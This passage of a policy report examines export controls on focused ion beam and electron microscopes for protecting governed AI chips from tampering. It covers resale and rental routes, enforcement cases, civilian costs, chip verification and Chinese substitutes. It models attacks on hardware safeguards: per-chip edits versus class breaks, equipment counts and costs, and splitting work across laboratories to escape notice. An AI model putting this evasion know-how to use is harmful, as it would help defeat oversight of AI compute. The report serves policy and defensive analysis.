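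Buyers could do the same with FIBs, probably faster, since a laboratory can install them without building a new factory. If the low estimate of 19 suitable instruments in China is right, 37 more would be enough for the three-year attack. At $3 million each, they would cost $111 million, about 4% of the $3 billion value of 100,000 AI chips. A government that wanted to limit the number of FIBs in China would have to impose the control with little warning, before China had bought them.

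The Match Act requires the Commerce Department, before extending the deadline for allies, to explain what officials have done to prevent stockpiling. Is-informed letters would give buyers less warning than a new control-list entry, so Commerce could send letters to the main US makers first and write the entry afterwards.

### How a used instrument changes hands

Second-hand instruments reach the market when a chip maker closes a laboratory, a university replaces old equipment or a company goes bankrupt. The owner may sell the instrument directly, list it on a marketplace such as Moov, sell it to a dealer who refurbishes and resells it, or trade it in to its manufacturer.

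A careful buyer, or the buyer's engineer, checks whether the chamber holds a vacuum, how narrow the beam is and how accurately the stage moves. The buyer also needs the software licences, manuals and service history. Engineers then have to take the instrument apart, pack it, and reassemble and calibrate it in its new laboratory. It may no longer meet its specification there, particularly if the floor vibrates more than in the old laboratory.

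Dealers often give prices only on request. ENISA's €200,000 line between low-end and high-end instruments is a rough guide to prices, because it applies to refurbished equipment as well as new. A used high-end FIB that sells for less than €200,000 could therefore count as low-end, even if it still works as well as it did when new.

The used trade can increase an attacker's stock even if manufacturers make no more instruments. If there are 750 suitable FIBs worldwide and owners sell 5% of them each year, about 37 come onto the market annually. An attacker who bought a third of those would acquire about 37 in three years. If there were only 75 worldwide, the attacker would acquire about four at the same rates. Both the 5% and the one-third are assumptions, but the comparison shows that the used trade is dangerous mainly if the worldwide stock is already large.

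US rules follow some used instruments and lose track of others. Take a laboratory in Malaysia that sells a FIB to a university in China:

- If the FIB was made in the United States, it remains under US export rules however many owners it has had. Most FIBs fall under 3B992, though, so the seller doesn't need a licence today unless the university is on the Entity List or officials have reason to restrict it.

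- If a new entry required a licence for China, the Malaysian seller would need one, even though neither party is American.

- If the FIB was made in Japan or Europe, US rules would apply only if it contained enough controlled US parts (normally more than 25% of its value, for China) or fell under a foreign direct product rule.

Malaysia's own export rules would apply in all three cases. A seller who knows that a US licence is required may still doubt that anyone will find out about the sale of one used instrument. Other sellers may not know a licence is required. For example, a university getting rid of old equipment may have nobody who understands US re-export rules.

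A register of serial numbers would help officials track high-end FIBs. Makers know where they delivered each one, and most owners contact the maker for parts or service. If the rules required sellers to report a change of owner, officials could notice when an instrument went missing. They would not get it back, but they could estimate an attacker's capacity better than they can from laboratory revenue.

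### Renting an instrument

An attacker may not need to own an instrument if it can hire a laboratory. Wintech, which has five laboratories in mainland China and one in Singapore, says it has served more than 2,000 customers, including chip designers, universities and makers of finished electronics. Its prospectus describes an industry of many small laboratories with no dominant company. An attacker could divide the work among several of them so that none saw the whole project.

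Export controls generally wouldn't stop someone from renting time on a focused ion beam (FIB) instrument, because the instrument stays where it is and the customer brings the chip. But renting a FIB is easier to police than renting AI chips in a foreign data centre, because someone has to deliver a chip to the laboratory, and the staff can see what it is.

Laboratories would certainly notice a per-chip attack. Treating 100,000 chips at 10 hours each would take a million hours and cost $200 million at $200 an hour. Spread over three years, that is $67 million a year, more than Wintech's 2023 revenue of 394 million yuan (about $55 million), of which $31 million came from failure analysis. A group of laboratories could do the work, but hundreds of their employees would probably know about it.

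A class break is much easier to hide. The $3 million equipment budget in the earlier example is about a tenth of one year's failure-analysis revenue at Wintech. Companies routinely send competitors' products for analysis, so a few AI chips would not look strange. If the customer asked only for images of certain areas, or for help finding active circuits, the staff might not realise that the areas held security circuits.

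Laboratories could be required to check their customers and report work on governed chips. This would work best if chip makers gave laboratories a way to recognise the protected areas, though designers might not want to reveal them. Foreign laboratories would have good reason to comply if they risked losing their supply of parts, but Chinese laboratories would have less, particularly if the customer was their own government.

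### What the Applied Materials case shows

The clearest recent example of controlled equipment reaching China through a third country involved ion implanters, large factory machines that fire ions into wafers to change their electrical properties. On 11 February 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, and its South Korean subsidiary. According to Mondaq, the companies shipped the machines to SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, and SMIC's subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022.

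Commerce had told Applied Materials in September 2020 that it needed a licence to supply these customers, and added them to the Entity List a few months later. The company then sped up a plan to move part of its manufacturing to South Korea. It partly built the machines in the United States, shipped them to Korea for assembly and testing, and sent them from there to China. Nearly all the parts came from the United States or passed through it.

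Applied Materials believed that the work in Korea made the machines foreign, and that they had too little controlled US content to need a licence. Commerce disagreed and held that they had remained American. It did not say how much foreign content or assembly would have made them foreign. An instrument maker with factories in several countries would face the same uncertainty under a FIB control unless the rule was clearer.

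The case shows that Commerce can reconstruct a supply chain when the seller is a large company with detailed records and the buyer is well known. It is much weaker evidence that Commerce could do the same for small instruments. A dealer selling one used FIB may keep few records, and the buyer could be a front company that closes afterwards. Unlike a smuggler, Applied Materials was also selling through its ordinary business, on a legal theory it thought was correct.

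Applied Materials' penalty was the maximum, twice the value of the transactions, so the shipments were worth about $126 million. A similar fine might not deter a dealer in FIBs. If the dealer sold a $3 million instrument for $6 million, the maximum fine would be $12 million, and the extra $3 million would exceed the expected fine if the chance of being fined was below 25%. Prison or a ban on future trade might worry the dealer more. Applied Materials got a three-year trading ban, but Commerce suspended it on condition that the company paid the fine and completed two audits.

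Enforcement was also slow, with the penalty coming three to five years after the shipments. An AI chip is useful for around three years, so an attacker who obtained FIBs in this way could have finished attacking a whole generation of chips before the seller was punished. To protect the chips, officials would have to stop the shipment or find the instruments soon afterwards.

Russia's imports of electron microscopes since the sanctions of 2022 would be a closer comparison, because these are small instruments that many countries sell and dealers can move through third countries. Customs figures under heading 9012 would again be a poor guide to attack capacity. They would suggest a serious failure of the sanctions if Russia imported a hundred basic SEMs, but would barely change if it imported two good FIBs, which could be enough for a class break.

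## Civilian users who would bear the cost of a control

Most buyers of electron microscopes and focused ion beam (FIB) tools work in chip factories, universities and companies that make products such as batteries and metal parts, and have no interest in attacking chips. An export control would cost some of them money and take up their time. The number affected would depend mainly on how broad the control is.

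### What honest users do with the instruments

A FIB lets researchers see inside a solid object. The beam cuts a clean face through the sample and an SEM images it. Repeating this hundreds of times builds a three-dimensional picture. A FIB can also cut slices about 100 nanometres thick for a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through the sample.

| User | Typical work | Does the work involve editing the finest wires of an advanced chip? |
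|---|---|---|
| Designer of advanced chips | Testing a correction before paying for a new production run | Yes |
| Chip factory | Cutting into a wafer to find out why part of it failed | Rarely |
| Battery laboratory | Looking for cracks and gaps in an electrode | No |
| Metals laboratory | Examining the place where a crack began | No |
| Biology laboratory | Thinning a frozen cell so that electrons can pass through it | No |

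Thermo Fisher Scientific sells electron microscopes for life sciences, materials science and semiconductors, according to its *Form 10-K*. In late 2025 the company also launched a fully automated FIB and SEM for chip factories, which use such instruments to monitor production and find faults in new processes faster.

Some ion-beam tools can't edit circuits. JEOL makes one that polishes a flat face on a sample before it goes into a microscope. According to a company notice reposted by Simply Wall St, JEOL has sold more than 2,000 of them since 2003, for use in electronics, ceramics, metals, batteries, polymers and life science. A rule covering all equipment that removes material with ions would cover this tool too, without making it harder to attack a chip.

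### Sales by sector and in China

JEOL's sales are the best available indication of how much makers could lose. Its annual securities report (2026) puts SEMs and FIBs in the same segment as other scientific instruments, such as mass spectrometers. The total sales below come from that report and cover the year to March 2026. The China figures come from Envalith's web page summarising JEOL's results, *Scientific & Metrology Instruments*, except for the scientific instruments figure, which is what remains after subtracting the other two segments.

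| JEOL segment | Total sales | Sales in China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific instruments, including SEMs and FIBs | ¥116.3 billion | ¥18.5 billion | 16% |
| Industrial equipment, including machines for making chip masks | ¥48.1 billion | ¥16.5 billion | 34% |
| Medical equipment | ¥14.9 billion | ¥0.6 billion | 4% |
| All | ¥179.4 billion | ¥35.6 billion | 20% |

At 160 yen to the dollar, JEOL's scientific sales in China come to about $116 million. SEMs and FIBs account for an unknown part of that.

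It is also unclear how much each kind of customer buys. Envalith lists universities, research institutions, chip makers and battery makers as the main customers for scientific instruments. JEOL tells investors that demand depends on government research budgets and companies' capital spending, and that cuts to US science funding have made the outlook uncertain. Publicly funded researchers therefore probably make up a large part of the market.

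JEOL's scientific sales in China fell 25% in a year, from ¥24.6 billion, so a new control would affect a shrinking business. Existing controls may already be reducing JEOL's sales. According to Quartr's *JEOL Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026), the company's total sales fell 39% in April to June 2026, mainly because of the timing of revenue and tighter export controls. The summary is machine-written and doesn't identify the controls or the products.

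One quarter's results are weak evidence, because many of JEOL's customers take delivery in March and the company sold its medical business on 1 April. Its full-year forecast is still ¥164 billion, almost exactly its sales in the previous year excluding medical equipment. JEOL apparently doesn't expect export controls to reduce its annual sales by much.

### Checking how owners use an instrument

Officials could try to spare honest users by approving sales only for permitted work, but this would be hard to enforce because a laboratory can use the same FIB on both batteries and governed chips. The samples are small, the images fit on a portable drive, and the instrument looks the same afterwards.

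An instrument that runs 6,000 hours a year is in use for about 115 hours a week, so a 10-hour job on a governed chip takes up less than a tenth of its weekly running time. If owners diverted a tenth of the time on China's suitable FIBs, estimated earlier at about 20 to 190 instruments, they could treat between 3,400 and 34,000 chips in three years while every laboratory still did mostly legitimate work.

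Usage logs are the cheapest safeguard. The instrument could record when the beam was on, how strong it was and where the stage moved. But the owner controls the computer that keeps the log, and could disconnect it or restore an older copy of the log. A tamper-resistant logging device would have to withstand tampering by the same well-equipped owner as the governed chip. Chip companies would also object to logs that revealed anything about unreleased designs. They might accept a count of beam hours, but like orders for spare parts, that would reveal only unusually heavy use. It would miss an owner who diverted the instrument for a tenth of the time.

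Site visits would catch more, but in China US officials need the Commerce Ministry's cooperation to make them. Suppose an attack takes three months and inspectors make one unannounced visit a year. They have a 25% chance of arriving during the attack. If they recognise it one time in five, the chance of catching it is 5%. Four visits a year at independent random times would raise that to about 19%. On the high estimate of China's stock, four visits would mean about 750 instrument checks a year, though inspectors could check several instruments on one trip.

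Visits would work much better against a laboratory treating thousands of chips, since it would have to store them somewhere. Visits would also confirm that the instrument was still there. Japanese machine-tool makers already fit some exported machines with sensors that lock the machine if somebody moves it, and FIB makers could do the same. Such sensors would hinder resale and smuggling but wouldn't stop the original buyer from misusing the instrument where it stood.

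Licence conditions could require the buyer to report its customers, keep records and refuse work on governed chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's September 2024 rule offers a model. It allowed foreign researchers from restricted countries to work with certain quantum technology without individual licences, in exchange for annual reports and record-keeping. An American university has much more to lose by filing a false report than a laboratory working for a foreign government does.

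The safeguards are therefore most feasible for the users who need the least monitoring. They could still speed up licensing for those users and give officials more time for doubtful cases.

### What a broad control would cost

If all the governments that host major makers stopped sales of SEMs and FIBs to China, JEOL would lose at most about ¥2.1 billion in profit a year, at the average margin for its scientific segment. That maximum assumes that every scientific instrument JEOL sells in China is an SEM or a FIB. In the short run, JEOL would lose more on each cancelled sale than the average margin, because it would still have to pay for its factories and research.

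Chinese retaliation could cost JEOL more than the control itself. JEOL's industrial equipment is far more profitable, and sales of it in China earn about ¥6.6 billion a year at that segment's average margin. China would be reluctant to give up mask-making machines that it can't replace, so it might retaliate against something else. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium to the United States the day after a round of US chip controls, and it suspended the ban in November 2025. FIBs need only tiny amounts of gallium, but other industries need far more, so the costs could fall on companies that don't sell microscopes.

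Thermo Fisher already warns investors about export licensing, countermeasures to US tariffs, and Chinese rules that favour local suppliers. A broad control would give Chinese officials another reason to steer universities and hospitals towards domestic products, including laboratory equipment unrelated to chips.

Buyers outside China would face delays if the control applied worldwide. In the 2024 rule, the Bureau gave exporters of quantum items to allied countries 60 days to apply for licences or set up compliance procedures. A buyer planning to run a FIB for 6,000 hours a year would lose about 990 hours in a 60-day wait. Buying those hours from a commercial laboratory at $200 each would cost about $200,000, or 7% of the price of a $3 million instrument. A university that uses its FIB for 1,000 hours a year would lose much less money, but a doctoral student might lose most of a term.

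A control could also affect foreign researchers inside the United States. Operating a controlled instrument doesn't generally count as an export, but if a new rule covered training and operating manuals, universities might have to check the citizenship of everyone who booked a focused ion beam (FIB) instrument. Some would probably exclude students from restricted countries to avoid mistakes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's approach to quantum technology would be less disruptive.

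The Bureau invited comments on the 2024 rule until 5 November of that year. It asked how the new framework would affect supply chains and compliance programmes, and whether the entries were clear. Officials drafting a FIB control should ask microscope makers and universities similar questions before deciding how much it should cover.

### Friction with allies

If the United States acted alone, Thermo Fisher would lose sales to JEOL, Hitachi High-Tech and European makers, and the control might barely affect Chinese buyers. If it claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made instruments, allied governments would have to accept US limits on what their companies could sell to universities.

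These governments already treat the industry as sensitive. In May 2026 a French review was holding up the Japanese company Shimadzu's purchase of Tescan, a Czech maker of electron microscopes and FIBs. In its *FY2025 (FYE3/2026) Financial Results Briefing Q&A Summary* (2026), Shimadzu attributes the delay to Tescan's business with the defence and nuclear industries and expects no major problem in the end.

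France's caution suggests that some allies might accept a narrow control on security grounds, but not that they would accept a broad one or let the United States write it. Japan's agreement would become even more valuable if a Japanese company completed its purchase of Tescan.

### The same instruments can verify chips

An agreement between rival countries might require each to check that the other's governed chips are genuine. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. Inspectors would take detailed images of some of the sampled devices and compare the images with the approved design.

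If inspectors image a share p of the chips and somebody has altered n of them, the chance of imaging at least one altered chip is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of chips imaged | Chance with 1,000 altered chips | Chance with 10,000 altered chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% |

These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that inspectors would recognise any alteration. Some changes to a transistor's chemistry don't show up in an ordinary image of the wiring. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) that no single technique protects a chip well enough, so imaging would be one check among several.

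Imaging also takes a lot of instrument time. If an SEM spends 100 nanoseconds on each 5-nanometre-wide pixel, a 200-million-pixel image takes 20 seconds. One layer of an H100 requires about 160,000 images, or 890 hours, so 15 layers would take more than two tool-years. Most laboratories could not check 100 whole chips at that rate. If the inspectors needed to check only a 4-square-millimetre area containing the security circuits, each chip would take about 65 hours, and one SEM could check 100 chips in a little over a year.

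The best instruments for checking chips are the mapping scanning electron microscopes (SEMs) in entry 3B903, which the United States controls with a presumption of denial for exports to China. That control already makes it harder for China to check chips made abroad. An ordinary SEM might be good enough to check a small area, but China would then have to trust that the rest of the chip couldn't interfere with the security circuits.

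A control on FIBs for circuit edits would interfere less with these image checks, because inspectors mainly need to remove layers and take pictures. But inspectors would also have to test whether the chip resists tampering. Aarne and Petrie want them to confirm that the chip disables itself when attacked, and want outside researchers to try new attacks on randomly selected samples. Researchers who have only older FIBs can't show that a chip would withstand attacks with the newest ones.

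A shared laboratory could solve part of this problem. Ilhan and colleagues recommend neutral third-party authorities to verify chips, which could own instruments that neither side would allow the other to import. Both sides could choose samples and watch the work. They would also have to trust the instruments' software, since a compromised microscope could produce a false image. China might insist on repeating some checks at home, in which case the control would need an exception.

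### The states that make the instruments

An export control can't restrain the countries that impose it. The United States, Japan and several European countries would keep their editing tools, and their governments could still use them on governed chips. This matters little if the purpose is to stop China from using smuggled American processors, but a great deal if the chips are supposed to enforce a treaty on everyone.

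Supplier states may not need failure-analysis equipment, because a government with influence over a chip's designer or manufacturer could add a hidden weakness before the chip left the factory. This would be much cheaper than editing thousands of finished chips. Restraining those governments requires checks on design and production. Aarne and Petrie suggest joint design work, international staff in the factories, and tests by someone other than the manufacturer.

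Two blocs that don't trust each other could each supply a security processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Each bloc could also build the enclosures that protect the other's AI chips, so that both would want the enclosures to be strong.

Controlling the instruments would make that exchange of enclosures uneven. Anyone attacking an American enclosure around China's chips would have older FIBs, while anyone attacking a Chinese enclosure around American chips would have the best ones. China could reasonably ask for something in return, such as more inspections of American data centres or access to the instruments to test its own enclosures. It might also refuse to sign. An export control could therefore help enforce restrictions on China but make it harder to negotiate an agreement China would accept.

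### Whether a narrow control would spare civilian users

A control limited to FIBs that can edit the finest layers of advanced chips would avoid most of this burden. Battery, metals and biology laboratories generally don't need to hit a buried wire they can't see. Some buy instruments with very fine beams, but the accuracy and depth thresholds suggested earlier could exempt most of those purchases.

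The number of licence applications would also be manageable. If China's stock of suitable FIBs grows as estimated earlier, laboratories there will buy roughly 6 to 70 a year between 2023 and 2027. Officials could examine 70 applications far more carefully than thousands for ordinary microscopes. At $3 million per FIB, lost sales would total $18 million to $210 million a year across all makers, and the upper figure would still matter to them.

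Even narrow limits could affect factories if they covered speed as well as accuracy. Automation lets an attacker process more chips, but it is also the main selling point of Thermo Fisher's new factory instrument. Officials could avoid affecting factories by controlling automation only on instruments accurate enough for circuit edits. With optical probes, civilian uses are harder to separate from attacks, because chip makers may need the same performance for ordinary debugging that an attacker needs to read a key.

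Few users would remain subject to the control, but they would lose a lot. A set of masks for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars, and a new production run takes months. A designer who can't edit a prototype may have to pay for an extra run to test a correction. Some American officials would welcome that cost to Chinese AI chip companies, but allied governments and Beijing would then have good reason to see the control as another attempt to hold back China's chip industry.

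Chip designers are the hardest applicants to judge because they are the main legitimate users of the equipment and also have the skills to attack a governed chip. Refusing them would place the full burden of the control on those users, while approving them would give them the best instruments under safeguards that would probably miss a few hundred hours of unapproved work.

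## Whether China could replace foreign tools with its own

An export control works only while buyers can't get an equally good instrument elsewhere. Chinese companies already sell scanning electron microscopes (SEMs), focused ion beam (FIB) tools and transmission electron microscopes, some with published specifications that match those of foreign models. None of the companies appears to have shown publicly that its tools can edit the wiring of an advanced chip.

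### What Chinese makers sell

CIQTEK, a Hefei company that grew out of the University of Science and Technology of China, makes a broad range of electron- and ion-beam instruments. Peking University's *CIQTEK*, a profile for a conference in October 2026, lists basic SEMs, sharper field-emission SEMs, high-speed SEMs, FIBs and transmission microscopes. KYKY in Beijing and Wuhan Jingce also make electron-beam instruments.

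CIQTEK's high-speed SEM, the HEM6000 (CIQTEK, 2026), could help an attacker map a large chip, since mapping one layer of an H100 takes roughly 160,000 images. If its stage is also accurate enough for the images to be stitched together, China may already have a substitute for the microscopes in entry 3B903.

The relevant product for altering chips is the DB550, a combined FIB and SEM. The table compares it with three Western instruments, and CIQTEK's newest transmission microscope, the TEM-F200, with competing foreign microscopes. Smaller numbers in the table mean finer detail.

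| Measure | Chinese instrument | Foreign instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Electron beam at high voltage | DB550: 0.9 nm at 15 kV | Helios NanoLab 650: 0.8 nm at 30 kV |
| Electron beam at 1 kV | DB550: 1.6 nm | Helios NanoLab 650: 0.9 nm; Scios 2: 1.4 nm |
| Gallium ion beam | DB550: 3 nm | McGill University's FIB: 2.5 nm |
| Transmission microscope, information limit | TEM-F200: 0.1 nm | Leading 200 kV models: 0.11 to 0.12 nm |

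The DB550's electron-beam figures come from CIQTEK, and its ion-beam figure comes from *CIQTEK FIB-SEM DB550*, a page by the distributor SciMed. CHTP, a laboratory at the University of British Columbia, describes the Helios, an older American model, in *Helios NanoLab 650 Focused Ion Beam SEM*. Thermo Fisher Scientific publishes the Scios 2 figure, and McGill University describes its own FIB.

According to its specifications, the DB550's ion beam is finer than the 7-nanometre beam used to read the RP2350's memory. But it would not have met the 2.5 nanometres that Fujian University of Technology required for its work on ceramics and steel.

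SciMed also lists a small manipulator for lifting out samples and a gas injection system, which FIBs use to deposit material or speed up cutting. Circuit edits that add a connection require gas injection. Foreign makers offer more time-saving options. ZEISS sells automation that repeats a stored procedure across users and laboratories, and a laser that reaches deeply buried structures faster. The Thermo Fisher instrument described in LSU's *Focused Ion Beam Microscopy & Nanofabrication* has a xenon ion beam and software that cuts and images a sample automatically. These features would matter more for treating thousands of chips than for studying a few.

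CIQTEK launched the TEM-F200 on 18 October 2026. The headline of 吴 (2026), *国产200kV透射电镜实现量产交付*, reports that the company has achieved volume delivery, but the article reports only the capacity for it. The information limit in the table is the finest detail in the instrument's signal, which may take computer processing to recover. Users can directly interpret detail only down to 0.25 nanometres. The foreign figures come from UA.News' *CIQTEK unveils 200-kilovolt TEM-F200 microscope in China* (2026), which relays a newspaper report and also mentions a 200 kV model that Suzhou Bozhon launched in 2025.

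An attacker could use transmission microscopes for research but not to alter a working processor, because preparing a sample destroys the chip. They matter here mainly as evidence of how well Chinese companies can build electron optics.

### Tests and orders

Manufacturers' specifications describe how a beam performs under good conditions, but not whether the instrument stays accurate through a long job or how often it ruins a sample.

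In its most relevant test, CIQTEK used the DB550 to cut a thin slice from a chip made with a 5 nm process, then examined the slice in a transmission electron microscope. According to CIQTEK, the silicon fins in the transistors were intact and the beam had not damaged their crystal structure. The company did the test itself and gives no failure rate.

Cutting a slice is also easier than editing a circuit. The rest of the chip doesn't have to keep working, and the operator can watch the cut face with the SEM while the FIB cuts, whereas the target of an edit is usually buried. The test is therefore evidence that Chinese tools can handle samples from advanced chips, but it is weak evidence about whether they could bypass a usage meter and leave the processor working.

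Purchases by demanding customers would be better evidence. CIQTEK reports that a DB550 is running at the microscope centre of GSEM, its distributor in South Korea. A distributor's centre is partly a showroom, so this shows that the product exists and has been exported, but not that a chip factory chose it over a foreign one.

Dongfang Jingyuan, a Beijing company that makes inspection equipment for chip factories, has stronger evidence of demand. According to Zhitong Finance's *Dongfang Jingyuan Science and Technology Innovation Board's IPO has been inquired* (2026), an unnamed "customer G" has placed batch orders for its latest SEMs that measure line widths and examine defects. The company has mass-produced an electron-beam defect detector for more than five years, but its high-voltage SEM is still in trials. These claims come from a company trying to sell shares, but a repeat buyer presumably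 found the machines useful.

Orders for wafer-inspection SEMs show that Chinese engineers can combine a good electron beam with an accurate stage and automation, but not that they can do the same with an ion beam. The orders also came at a high cost, since the company lost 478 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of 317 million.

### How much of the market they have

China imported all its transmission electron microscopes until January 2024, when the Bioland Laboratory in Guangzhou unveiled the TH-F120. South China Morning Post's *China enters hi-tech imaging race with new ‘core’ electron microscope* reports that China imported 300 in 2022 for 3 billion yuan ($416 million). That is about $1.4 million each.

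For SEMs and FIBs, company revenue is only a rough guide to market share. CIQTEK's total sales, which include quantum instruments, were 663 million yuan (about $94 million) in 2025, according to Zhitong Finance's *Guogi Company (688828.SH), which focuses on high-end scientific instrument research and development* (2026). JEOL alone sold about $116 million of scientific instruments in China in the year to March 2026. Foreign makers therefore probably still have most of the market, but the gap is closing quickly. CIQTEK's revenue grew 37% in 2025, while JEOL's scientific sales in China fell 25%.

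### The parts that are hard to make

A Chinese maker that buys its hardest-to-make parts abroad would be vulnerable to a control on those parts. The table lists what two developers claim to make themselves. CIQTEK developed the DB550, and a Guangzhou team developed the TH-F120C, a transmission microscope for frozen biological samples launched on 21 November 2026.

| Part | What makes it hard | Chinese claim |
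|---|---|---|
| Electron source | A tiny tip has to emit a bright, steady beam | TH-F120C team makes its own |
| Ion source | It has to stay stable for 1,000 hours or more | CIQTEK claims control of all critical parts, without naming the source |
| Column | Its lenses have to focus the beam to a few nanometres | CIQTEK makes its own ion column; the TH-F120C team designed its own electron optics |
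| High-voltage supply | Any drift blurs or moves the beam | TH-F120C team makes its own |
| Detector | It has to pick up weak signals with little noise | TH-F120C team makes its own camera |
| Stage | It has to move a sample by nanometres and then hold still | TH-F120C has a nanometre-scale stage; CIQTEK designs the DB550's |
| Navigation and editing software | It has to guide the beam to a target that the operator can't see | Both claim control software, but neither mentions circuit edits |

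The claims about the TH-F120C come from *China unveils homegrown 120kV cryo-electron microscope built on HarmonyOS, breaking foreign monopoly* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. It reports a voltage drift of two parts per million an hour, or about a quarter of a volt at 120,000 volts. If accurate, that suggests real progress on one of the hard parts of building such a microscope.

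A company that describes a stage as "made in-house" may have designed it but still imported its motors and position sensors. 吴 reports that Chinese users of transmission microscopes have long relied on foreign suppliers for key parts, repairs and software. Global Times lists limited access to imported components among the problems the Guangzhou team had to overcome, but doesn't identify the components. Vacuum pumps, position sensors and specialised electronics are likely candidates, but that is a guess.

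Software may be the biggest gap for circuit edits. An editing FIB's software has to align the chip's layout with what the operator can see, correct for small distortions and stop the cutting at the right layer. Customers who edit chips every day help the maker find errors in the software. A Chinese maker whose customers mostly prepare samples gets much less of this feedback.

CIQTEK's five product lines also don't include optical probes, which an attacker might need to steal a key from a processor without destroying it. A control on those probes could stay effective longer than one on FIBs, unless another Chinese company already makes something comparable.

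### Delay and a protected market

Export controls could make Chinese laboratories wait for domestic instruments to catch up, but they could also shorten that wait by removing the foreign competition Chinese toolmakers face.

A narrow control could make a big difference to a company of CIQTEK's size. On the earlier estimates, Chinese laboratories buy 6 to 70 suitable FIBs a year, worth $18 million to $210 million, or between a fifth and more than twice CIQTEK's 2025 revenue. A control would also give chip designers a strong reason to help a domestic maker fix an unreliable FIB, which they have little reason to do while they have reliable foreign ones.

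China was already trying to replace foreign microscopes, so a control would speed up an existing programme. A state newspaper put transmission microscopes on a list of 35 "choke point" technologies in 2018, and the researchers behind the TH-F120 had started work in 2016. Chinese makers can also raise money without a ban on foreign FIBs. In the summer of 2026, CIQTEK offered 40.01 million shares at 21.22 yuan each, worth about 849 million yuan ($120 million) in total, according to its listing notice.

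The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *New Core Arena, Hard-Tech Future* (2026) reports that the combined revenue of 129 listed chip-industry companies rose 25.4% in 2025. The exchange attributes the growth to demand for AI computing, faster replacement of foreign products and a recovery in other markets, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

The protected market also affects when a control should start. Suppose that without a control, Chinese makers would match the best editing FIBs of 2027 by 2035, and that a protected market would cut the remaining time by a quarter. Suppose also that the governed chips come into wide use in 2032.

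| Control starts | Chinese equivalent arrives | Delay that remains after 2032 | Suitable FIBs sold to China from 2027 until the control starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2033 | 1 year | None |
| 2031 | 2034 | 2 years | 24 to 280 |

Waiting until 2031 gains a year, but four more years of open sales may outweigh that gain. On the low estimate, those sales would raise China's stock of suitable FIBs from about 43 to 67, more than the 56 needed to treat 100,000 chips in three years. On the high estimate, China would already have enough in 2027. Starting early is therefore better against per-chip attacks if the true stock is near the low estimate, but neither date helps much if it is near the high one.

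A control without allied support would have little of either effect, because Chinese laboratories could keep buying from Japanese and European makers.

### What happened with chipmaking equipment

The nearest precedent is the US controls on chipmaking equipment, expanded in October 2022. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told Congress that the controls had slowed China but left large gaps. He helped develop US export-control policy, so he has some stake in its reputation.

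By his figures, China's best production of logic chips was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by November 2025. China could not make anything better than a 7 nm chip at scale. But the Netherlands also stopped exporting extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China in 2019. These machines print the finest patterns, and only ASML makes them. The wider gap therefore reflects that ban as well as the 2022 rules.

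Chinese toolmakers supplied 14% of their home market in 2023, more than double their share in 2020. McGuire thought that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than a 90 nm chip, a generation first sold in 2004. He cited a forecast by ASML's chief executive that China would need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines. ASML has an interest in its machines looking hard to copy, but China still relies on imports for lithography and etching, and its domestic products lag in precision, according to a 2026 listing document published by HKEX, the Hong Kong exchange.

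McGuire also estimated that five American, Dutch and Japanese companies had a 100% share in metrology and inspection tools, the category closest to failure analysis. Dongfang Jingyuan's sales suggest this figure was too high, at least if less advanced tools count. China seems to be doing better with electron-beam inspection than with lithography.

Chinese chip production has grown faster than Chinese toolmaking because the country's chip factories use foreign machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion lithography machines from ASML in 2024. SMIC prints the same layer several times to get finer patterns than these machines were built for. Its 5 nm process reportedly costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, with as few as 20% of the chips working. These results are better evidence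 that China can buy foreign tools before controls tighten than that it can replace them.

The controls also left a gap for components. Commerce put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, but allied companies could still sell them parts, and many tools work with parts from competing suppliers. Ball (2025) argues in *Export Control Loopholes* that this lets Chinese companies rebuild advanced equipment for themselves. Even some parts of EUV machines remain legal to sell to China.

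If FIB controls also left out parts, they could be worse than useless in the long run, because they would shield Chinese FIB makers from foreign competition at home while still letting them buy the best foreign parts. The American Enterprise Institute proposes controlling whole lithography machines first, because assembling one from parts is much harder than buying one. That reasoning is weaker for FIBs. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and a FIB presumably has far fewer, so a good laboratory has a better chance of building or improving one. Officials should therefore control ion columns and precise stages from the start.

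Allied companies also took some of the business that US companies lost. McGuire cites a congressional finding that ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to Chinese customers off limits to US companies between 2022 and 2024. Their total sales to China grew by only 50%.

### Why a laboratory needs less than a factory

A state laboratory looking for a class break may need only one working FIB. It can accept slow work, frequent repairs and ruined chips at levels that would bankrupt a factory.

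Suppose a research team needs ten working chips with ten edits each. Edits succeed 99% of the time with a good foreign FIB and 80% of the time with a poor Chinese one.

| | Good FIB | Poor FIB |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that survive ten edits | 90% | 11% |
| Chips used to get 10 working ones | 11 | 93 |
| Cost of those chips at $30,000 each | $330,000 | $2.8 million |
| Chips ruined to get 100,000 working ones | 11,000 | 830,000 |
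| Cost of the ruined chips | $320 million | $25 billion |

The poor-quality FIB adds about $2.5 million to the class-break project, or a quarter of the $10 million budget assumed earlier, which a government could easily afford. In the per-chip attack, the same FIB would ruin eight chips for every one that survived, so the attack would not be worthwhile. Export controls could therefore stop per-chip attacks as long as Chinese FIBs are worse than foreign ones, but they could stop a class break only if Chinese FIBs could barely do the job.

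The state also doesn't need a commercially viable tool. It could pay a company to build a few editing FIBs by hand, at several times the price of a foreign one. In the earlier example, each extra million dollars in the tool's price added only $333 to the cost of an attempt, so an expensive domestic FIB would serve almost as well as a cheap one.

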